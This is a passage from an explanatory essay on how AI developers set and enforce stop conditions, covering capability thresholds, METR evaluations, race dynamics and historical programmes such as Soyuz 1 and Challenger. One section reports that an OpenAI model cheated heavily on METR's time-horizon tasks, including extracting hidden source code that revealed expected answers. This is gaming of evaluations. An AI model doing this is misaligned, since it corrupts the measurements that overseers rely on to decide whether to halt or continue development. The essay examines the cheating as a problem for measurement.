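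A safety margin puts the limit below the dangerous level, to allow for imperfect tests and for progress before the next test. Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold margin, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. The company later conceded that its tests in one area had not been built to establish this margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from the dangerous level. It removed the figure in 2024. Google has instead used an "early warning" level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed this level for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards.

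METR has tried to assess the next model along with the current one. It concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous. When it examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, it could therefore check whether the model was an ordinary increment or a break from the trend. This saves work, but the earlier conclusion applies to new models only as long as progress stays incremental.

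Even with a margin, testers may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI had similar doubts about hacking before it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

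A stop condition has to specify in advance what the developer will do when evaluation results are inconclusive. If the developer halts only on proof of danger, it will fail to stop when poor tests miss a danger. If it continues only on proof of safety, it will halt almost everything once the tests saturate, including safe models.

### A halt at a two-month time horizon

One proposal would halt development when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon, a metric from METR, exceeds two months. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading AI conference will accept, so a model with this horizon might do a substantial piece of AI research by itself. The proposer concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary, but it is more definite than OpenAI's threshold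 for AI self-improvement. That threshold includes a fivefold acceleration of progress lasting "several months", and there is no agreed way to measure the acceleration.

To find the horizon, METR gives a model tasks that people have also completed and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. If a model completes nearly all the short tasks, the estimate of h depends heavily on the few long ones.

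"Two months" could mean about 350 hours of work, at 40 hours a week, or about 1,460 calendar hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months. At that rate, a developer that used calendar hours would halt about eight months later than one that used working hours.

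The proposal also has no safety margin, because the halt comes when the model already has the feared ability. A limit of 100 working hours would leave a margin of about seven months at the same pace of progress. That would cover a six-month gap between tests, but not much measurement error. For example, METR's best estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated what would happen if it discarded them or counted them as successes. Against a limit of 100 hours, the results are as follows:

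| Treatment of cheating | Best estimate | 95% interval | Halt if the best estimate passes 100 hours | Halt if the interval reaches 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No | Yes |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes |

A rule such as "halt at 100 hours" leaves two choices open, and the same test of the same model can therefore require a halt or not, depending on how they are made. None of the three ways of treating cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure can make the horizon too short, because a model that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out. Counting it as success can make the horizon far too long, because stealing the answer to a week-long task may take minutes. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most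 informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

How the rule counts cheating also affects how long a developer would expect to have before reaching the limit. With a doubling every four months, OpenAI's models would reach the full two-month limit about twenty months after the June test if cheating counts as failure, nine months after the test if METR discards the cheating attempts, and within six weeks of it if cheating counts as success. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the rule would have to specify those too.

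METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the longest tasks take about a day, so even without cheating, a 100-hour horizon would be well beyond the length of any task in the test. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This was sensible, but it meant relying on an argument instead of the score. A developer that wanted to keep the numerical limit would need another clause, perhaps one that treats an unreliable result as a trigger for stopping until testers have closed the loopholes and repeated the test.

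METR has since updated its measurements, in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks make it easier to measure whether a model has reached a two-month limit. But a company that had set its limit on the old tasks would have to decide whether the same number still applied, possibly while a model was close to the limit.

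The horizon may also measure the wrong thing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research. If he is right, halting at a two-month horizon on METR's tasks would be a false stop, at least if the feared ability is independent research. But his data include little from Anthropic, where METR found signs of a marked acceleration.

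### A halt when progress doubles

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the speed of AI progress instead of success on particular tasks. Painter explains that developers watch for this ability because, if AI systems can improve themselves, it becomes hard to rule out any other dangerous ability for long. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation brings a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Crossing the threshold leads to planned security and monitoring measures but no automatic halt. Another developer could use the same definition to trigger a halt.

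In February 2026, Anthropic defined the acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April the company chose the first meaning and added an example. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so the gain must be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

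It matters whether a limit is set on researchers' productivity or on the company's research progress. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes polls and interviews that METR conducted at Anthropic. Users of the company's best internal model said on average that AI made them about twelve times as productive. If their estimates were even roughly right, they would have far exceeded a limit of doubled productivity. Anthropic's measured progress had only about doubled, since more productive researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

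The April wording compared the actual rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and would now gain only 5 without AI help because research has become harder, but AI help keeps the gain at 10. Progress is then twice what it would be without AI, although it is no faster than before. In July, Anthropic excluded such cases by requiring that progress also be double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant AI help, which in this example means 20 points a year. The April wording also required only that the trend "could" lead to further acceleration, while the July wording requires that this "seems likely". Both changes made the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic made them because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not merely a steady pace that depends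 on AI. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR then spent eleven weeks examining progress at the company. On an index that combines benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is below 2, but the interval is too wide to say firmly whether the true figure is. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 before METR added recent unreleased models.

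Whether the threshold has been met also depends on what caused the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power. Its overall best guess, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that progress had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, the rate without AI would then be 1.2 times the old rate, and the current rate would be only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. That would not meet the threshold, even though progress has doubled since last year. But if AI was already helping before October 2025, the old rate is too high a baseline and the true ratio is larger. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

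Anthropic reached a similar view within days, but on different grounds. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that quotes the company's stock-market filings, Zinner (2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November because of what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers progress that the company either observes or expects. Including expected progress gives earlier warning, but it also makes the trigger date depend on the company's own forecast.

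### A fixed score or an argument

Under its first policy, Anthropic specified evaluations in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. This is a safety case based on what the model can't do, and in principle the trigger is the company's failure to make it.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. Tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or cause a model to be stopped when it is still well short of the real threshold. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it had become impractical to ask the board to approve them beforehand. The company had already replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it believed were better. It had also planned to require stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive independently, but decided in 2024 that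 those abilities called only for more tests and faster preparation. On this view, Anthropic's original rule would have led to a false alarm. A sceptic could reply that any company will find its old limits too strict as its models approach them.

In an argument, a developer can account for everything it knows, including that a test has stopped working. METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol was useful for that reason. But only experts with access to private evidence can check a long argument, whereas anyone can check whether a result exceeds a numerical limit. A company that wants to continue can also usually produce such an argument. Anthropic accepts that developers may differ widely on what makes a risk assessment good.

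In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which doesn't mean the risk was high. If the limit had been a fixed score, exceeding it would have had a known consequence, but Anthropic's policy requires no automatic response when a reviewer finds the case unconvincing.

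An outside board with the power to grant exceptions, as for incident counts, could combine a fixed limit with case-by-case judgment. A score over the limit would halt the model unless the board accepted a written case for continuing, so a poor test would cause a delay instead of a permanent ban.

Painter suggests that developers may also need triggers based on how people use AI, or on reports of incidents. Anthropic already publishes a figure that could serve as a trigger based on use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. A company could promise to halt when this share reaches 50%,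 and the measure would not saturate as a test does. But the company would have to define a task as carefully as the maker of the coding agent has to define a run, and outsiders couldn't check the figure without the company's records.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final determination. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it afterwards, and have to approve it only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create. Anthropic must get an outside review if it has concluded that a model crosses the research threshold and has also redacted important parts of its report. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the review that might have caught the mistake is not compulsory, although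 the trust can still ask for one.

Newman and colleagues object to leaving such decisions to companies that profit from a release. They point out that food and drug producers cannot be the sole judges of their products' safety, and want governments, universities and civil society to help set and check the thresholds. Anthropic largely agrees in principle, writing that third parties would ideally decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough.

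Anthropic's own record supports the objection. In August 2026, the company reported that its models had not crossed the research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company acknowledged in a filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration at once. The delay could be due to self-interest or to the difficulty of seeing a change of trend while it is happening. According to Zvi, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

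Outside evaluators rarely have the independence that this role requires. OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol where they relied on private information, though METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight. Its test of Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did not use it.

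The eleven-week investigation went much deeper, but the public can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, because publishing proof that a method accelerates AI research could mean publishing the method. A government body or a standing panel with secure access could check the evidence without publishing it, as long as the developer could not veto its finding.

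Even a fully independent panel would have faced the same uncertain numbers. METR had far more access than outsiders normally get, and it could only put the acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate. A panel that halts when the best estimate reaches a factor of 2 will act later than one that halts when it can no longer rule out a factor of 2. A developer that wants a usable limit has to choose between these rules before the evaluators report.

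## Why competition weakens a promise to stop

A developer can define its trigger precisely, have an independent panel do the evaluation, and still continue deploying when the trigger is met, because by then continuing may be better for the company. This can happen even if the managers were sincere when they wrote the rule and have learned nothing since that makes the danger look smaller. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best rule to announce in advance may no longer be the best one to follow later.

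### A rule that its author wants to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it says it won't pay for flood defences. But people can work out that once the houses are standing, the government will build dams rather than let them flood, so they build and the government pays. Patents create a similar temptation. Inventors invent because the state promises them a monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it.

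Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the government makes the best available choice at every date, taking past behaviour as given and expecting to choose in the same way later. That sounds sensible, but people's past behaviour depended on what they expected the government to do now. When the government decides about the dam, it weighs only the effects from that day on. The best plan would also include this term:

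(effect of the later decision on earlier behaviour) × (value of that change in behaviour)

A consistent policy is the best one only if this term is zero. On the flood plain it is large, because a believable refusal would have kept people away. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a government that considers the whole future has no reason to count an effect that lies in the past.

The same thing can happen to the maker of the coding agent. If hospitals expect the company to keep the agent running whatever happens, they won't pay for a fallback. Withdrawing the agent after the sixth incident would then do real harm, which gives the company a respectable reason not to do it. If the hospitals had believed the stop condition, they would have kept a fallback, and the halt would have done little harm.

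A more flexible rule still has this problem. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, points out that a rule can set different responses to different circumstances in advance. A stop condition does this when, for example, it lets a company continue after five incidents but requires it to halt after six. After the sixth incident, the managers still have to halt even though halting no longer looks best to them.

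In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described giving up the power to change one's mind as a remedy. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. But if the buyer signs an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the seller has to take him seriously, so having fewer options strengthens the buyer's position. Schelling also observes that a company benefits from other people's ability to sue it, because otherwise nobody would lend it money or sign a contract with it.

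An AI company that publishes a safety policy its own board can amend is in the position of the buyer before the bet.

### The price of ignoring a trigger

Suppose a firm's system has met its stop condition. If the firm continues, it earns $10 billion and runs a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. It would bear only $50 billion of that harm, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Its expected loss is therefore $1 billion, and continuing is worth $9 billion to it. So the firm continues, even though society's expected loss is $20 billion, twice what the firm earns.

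With these figures, the firm would halt voluntarily only if the chance of disaster were above 20%. Ignoring the benefit to customers, society would be better off with a halt if the chance were above 1%. Between 1% and 20%, managers who correctly calculated the firm's interest and acted on it would not halt, even though halting would be better for society.

A penalty for ignoring the trigger has to exceed $9 billion to change the firm's choice, or $18 billion if the firm thinks it has only an even chance of having to pay. Liability for the harm would make halting the better financial choice only if the firm had to bear more than $500 billion of the trillion, and it doesn't have $500 billion. A penalty for ignoring the trigger is due before any disaster, while the firm can still pay.

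A firm might even want a penalty for breaking its promise to halt, because the penalty makes the promise believable and the firm never expects to pay it. Suppose a believable promise is worth $2 billion at the outset, because cautious customers sign up and regulators leave the firm alone. The firm sees a 10% chance that the trigger will ever come, and halting would then cost it $9 billion. The expected cost of the promise is therefore $0.9 billion, which leaves the firm $1.1 billion ahead. Without the penalty, customers who can do the same sums would know that the firm would carry on after the trigger, so the promise would be worth nothing to them.

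Once the chance of reaching the trigger passes 22%, the promise costs more than the $2 billion it brings in, and a firm that can revise its policy every year will drop it. We should therefore expect firm promises while dangerous systems look remote and softer ones as those systems get closer, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy fits that pattern, but it also fits the company's own explanation that its earlier rules were too rigid.

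### Two firms at the same trigger

Much of the $10 billion that a firm gives up by halting would go to a rival. Suppose two firms sell similar agents, both agents meet the same stop condition, and each firm must decide whether to halt for a year. A firm that halts alone loses $10 billion of business to the other. If both halt, customers make do with older software and each firm loses $1 billion. Each agent left running has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster at either firm would cost each of them $50 billion because governments would act against the whole industry.

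The table shows one firm's result, in billions of dollars compared with a normal year. In the last column, each firm finds out within two weeks whether the other has halted, and resumes if the other hasn't.

| This firm | Rival | No way to check | Check within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | −1 | −1 |
| Continues | Halts | +9 | −1.6 |
| Halts | Continues | −11 | −2.4 |
| Continues | Continues | −2 | −2 |

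If the firms can't check whether the other has halted, each does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both continue and lose $2 billion each, although both would have preferred the joint halt. If they can check, a firm whose rival halts should halt too, because cheating brings only two weeks of extra business before the race starts again. But a firm whose rival continues still does better by continuing. Both halting and both continuing are then stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. With these figures, the joint halt is stable as long as each firm can detect cheating within about four and a half weeks. The table doesn't include society's expected loss when both continue, which is about $40 billion.

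Some writers think the real AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* measures each state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula leaves out the danger from the AI itself, on the grounds that defeat by an opponent seems immediate while loss of control lies in the future, and the prisoner's dilemma follows almost automatically from that assumption.

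Models that include a disaster that hurts everyone often have a middle range of risk in which it is stable for all players to be safe and also stable for all to be unsafe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates this range for a game in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players get 59 points each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one gets about 122 if no disaster strikes, so being unsafe against a safe player is the better choice until the chance of disaster reaches 51.5%. Two unsafe players get 68 points each if they escape disaster, while a safe player facing an unsafe one gets only 5.4, so being safe against an unsafe player is the better choice only above 92%. Between those values, each player does better by matching the other, so they can settle on either outcome. The percentages depend on the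 game's prizes and are not estimates for real companies.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give firms more freedom. Two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees what the other does. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, and then grows with the distance. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of development. A single number, λ, summarises the risk of racing from the point where both firms are level with safety research. The results are:

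- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is not stable and the firms race.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.
- Between the two values, both are stable.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the top speed of development, the two values are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both values, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Companies that think the risk is low will race, however well they can observe each other.

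In practice, AI companies observe each other poorly, because a company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it. When Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their model, restraint in the middle range survives only if the delay is short enough. If the delay is longer, a company that abandons restraint can build a large lead before its rival responds. A promise to halt releases would therefore reassure a rival much less than a promise that also covered internal models and that the rival could check.

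Visibility has a stronger effect in a related model. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a company that stops can never restart. Both companies eventually stop if each would see the other's stop at once and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from further progress. If they would learn of a stop too slowly, they may both race until disaster strikes. The ban on restarting probably helps for Schelling's reason, since a company that can't restart has shown its rival that the race is over. Real halts have restart conditions, so they reassure rivals less.

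Fudenberg and Koh also model trust by letting each company suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every outcome the model allows ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company would prefer to stop second and faster detection means it loses less by waiting.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies would rather halt together than race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements did not bind either company, and neither man had to say what he would do if a rival kept going.

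### Racing to the precipice

Companies can also respond to a race by cutting their precautions instead of openly refusing to stop. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the best-known model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and otherwise a disaster.

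A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting an equally safe rival win, so the team gains εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the cost, ε/n, when

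s = µ ÷ (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

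The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, so that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as giving up all precautions:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
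| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With the importance of capability (µ) at 10 and enmity (e) at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

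Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. Once they know all the capabilities, a leader with a close rival knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. This is compatible with the finding that visibility helps companies stop together, which depends on companies reacting to one another. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint. In practice, it is hard to get the benefit of visibility without the danger, because a company that proves it has halted may also reveal how far ahead or behind it is.

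The model also fits today's AI companies poorly because it assumes a single race, settled when the first team crosses the finish line. These companies release one system after another, overtake each other, and can still profit from second place. That should reduce the pressure to take extreme risks, unless the companies believe that a decisive lead is coming, for instance through AI that improves itself. They may well believe this, and the model's results depend on what the teams believe about the prize.

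In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster. The model is too optimistic on this point because it leaves out the combined risk from all the losers. A developer in third place can release an AI system that helps someone make a weapon, and its agents can do damage while the developer is still behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and that teams know how much risk they are taking. Some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so it may slow a company down little or not at all. And a company that can't reliably measure how dangerous its models are may cut precautions more than it intends to.

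Finally, the model includes only the teams. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, so they have more reason for caution than the firm in the earlier example, which would lose only $50 billion in a $1 trillion catastrophe. The percentages in the table shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but the results on enmity and close rivals seem likely to hold under more realistic assumptions.

### The argument against halting alone

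In all these models, a developer that continues acts in its own interest. Some developers go further and claim that a careful company does harm if it halts alone. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to reduce its own risks regardless of what others do. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

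Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A rival is close enough to take or extend the lead during the halt.
2. That rival is less careful, and won't halt too.
3. The company that halts can do less to make AI safe.
4. The danger this adds is greater than the danger that the halt removes.

People often overlook the last premise. Suppose the careful company's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless company's has a 4% chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.9%. If the careful company halts and its rival's risk stays the same, the chance falls to 4%. Halting increases the overall risk only if it pushes the rival's risk above about 5.9%, an increase of nearly half. This could happen if the rival gained many new customers and relaxed its precautions, but a company that uses the argument ought to explain why it expects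 such a large increase.

The answer may be different if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A halt by the leader then reduces the risk until the rival catches up, but a halt by a company in second place doesn't reduce it. If the rival was already working at full speed, the leader's halt changes who owns the most advanced system without making that system more capable than it would have been. Whether the halt ends up adding risk then depends on how much less careful the new leader is.

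A company with a five-month lead can halt for three months and still be ahead. Anthropic still promises in its policy to delay in some cases where it has a significant lead. Even a company with a small lead may lose little by slowing down. In one such example, Fudenberg and Koh compare a leader that races at once with one that slows to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up, then races. Slowing down reduces the leader's expected payoff from 0.3448 to 0.3396, or by about 1.5%. A purely selfish company would still race at once, but one that cared even slightly about the harm to others might slow down. The figures come from parameters chosen to illustrate the model, and a real company's loss could be much larger.

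A leader also gives up less in a joint halt than it may fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries deciding whether to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, puts the front-runner's chance of eventually winning, if both pause, at

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is again about 2.718, Δ is the size of the lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A lead equal to the uncertainty gives the front-runner a 73% chance, and a lead three times as large gives it 95%. The practical difficulty is that a company often can't measure its lead, because its rivals' best models may be secret.

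The argument that competition weakens a promise to stop assumes that rivals won't stop too. A rival might treat the halt as a chance to take customers, staff and investors. But if the company halted because of a fault that similar models probably share, it can publish its evidence. Any rival that continued would then do so knowing about the fault, and its customers and regulators would know too. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several competing companies expressed support after Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. That makes it harder to claim that nobody would follow, although supporting a general slowdown is much easier than joining a particular halt.

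Whether safety research continues during a halt depends on the scope of the stop condition. A company that stops training new models can still sell its existing ones and pay its researchers to study them. It could even move engineers from product work to safety. A company that takes everything off the market loses income, and perhaps the staff who joined to work on the most advanced systems. Anthropic's argument is most convincing where safety research needs access to the newest models, because some faults may appear only in those. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats safety research as advancing at the same speed whatever the companies do. A halt would improve safety less than the paper's model implies if it slowed that research, and more if the halted company put more people on it.

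Suppose three companies each believe that the other two are less careful. Each concludes that it must continue for the sake of safety, so all three continue, even though none of them is the reckless company the others had in mind. This argument can be sound for a company that really is more careful than its rivals. But at least one company must be the least careful, and its managers have a strong incentive to believe that another company is. Asking the companies won't settle the question, so the argument can't justify waiving a stop condition without an independent comparison of their safeguards. *The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter article from The AI Monitor, reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic. It calls the company's reasoning serious but says it proves less than it seems to, because if a company can't stop alone, that is a reason to give someone else the power to stop it.

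The argument also covers fewer cases than companies may want, because it is about catastrophic risks that depend on who leads the field. If the coding agent has its sixth incident, its maker can't claim that withdrawing it would endanger the world, unless customers would switch to something worse. Even for catastrophic risks, the argument doesn't rule out a halt that ends when the company's lead runs out, or a promise to halt if others do.

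A developer that accepts the argument could write down its conditions before any trigger occurs. It could specify how close a rival must be, how much weaker that rival's safeguards must be, and who outside the company will judge both. If it leaves those questions open, its managers will have to decide how dangerous their rivals are when judging them dangerous would let the company keep selling its product.

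## Programmes in which the schedule overrode repeated failures

Spaceflight and aviation have unusually full records of programmes that continued after repeated failures because of pressure from a deadline or a rival. Four of the best-known cases are the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 1, the American space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and the Boeing 737 MAX. Only Challenger was under a formal stop condition, and the manager who imposed it could also waive it.

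### Soyuz 1

By April 1967, the Soviet Union had not put anyone into space for two years. In that time, American astronauts had flown ten Gemini missions and practised the docking that a Moon landing would require. In reply, the Soviet Union planned to launch Vladimir Komarov alone in Soyuz 1, a new type of spacecraft, and three cosmonauts in a second Soyuz a day later. After the spacecraft docked, two of the three cosmonauts would spacewalk to Komarov's ship.

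All three uncrewed tests of Soyuz had gone badly. In November 1966, the first spacecraft couldn't hold its orientation in orbit and self-destructed on the way down. In December, the second's escape system fired on the launch pad and set the rocket on fire. The third reached orbit in February 1967 but returned with a hole burned through its heat shield and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea. Before Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, the same design bureau had successfully flown the final version of his capsule twice without a crew. The state commission that approved launches didn't require the same of Soyuz and instead accepted an explanation and a repair for each fault.

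One of Soyuz 1's solar panels failed to open, which left Komarov short of power, and controllers cancelled the second launch. He steered the capsule back by hand, but its main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died on impact. The second spacecraft probably had the same parachute fault, so cancelling its launch may have saved three lives.

Historians agree on the failed tests and on the political wish for a success in the fiftieth year of the revolution, but not on who knew what. In the most famous version, engineers had listed 203 faults, Gagarin helped to send a memo about them to the Soviet leadership, and Komarov flew only to keep Gagarin, his backup, from dying in his place. This account comes mainly from a former KGB officer's recollections, published three decades later, and historians such as Asif Siddiqi have found little to support it. The cause of the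 parachute failure is also uncertain. The official investigators thought air pressure had squeezed the parachute's container, while Boris Chertok, a senior engineer on the project, suspected that resin had leaked into it during manufacture.

The diary of Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of the cosmonauts, is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. He was not fully confident that the flight would succeed, but he didn't think he had strong enough grounds to oppose it.

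A rule about failed tests might have saved Komarov, even though none of the earlier tests had revealed the parachute fault that killed him. If the commission had insisted on another uncrewed flight, the parachute would probably have failed with nobody on board.

### Challenger and the launch constraint

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, with two rubber O-rings at every joint to keep the burning gas inside. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall centre, which supervised the company, had not expected hot gas to reach the rings. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the official inquiry of 1986, describes how they responded to damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

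The second shuttle flight, in 1981, came back with 0.053 inches burned from one ring. A year later, Marshall conceded that the second ring was not a dependable backup, so a leak at one joint could destroy the shuttle. In March 1984, managers justified the next flight with a calculation that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, a margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in the joint next to the nozzle lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup ring also began to burn.

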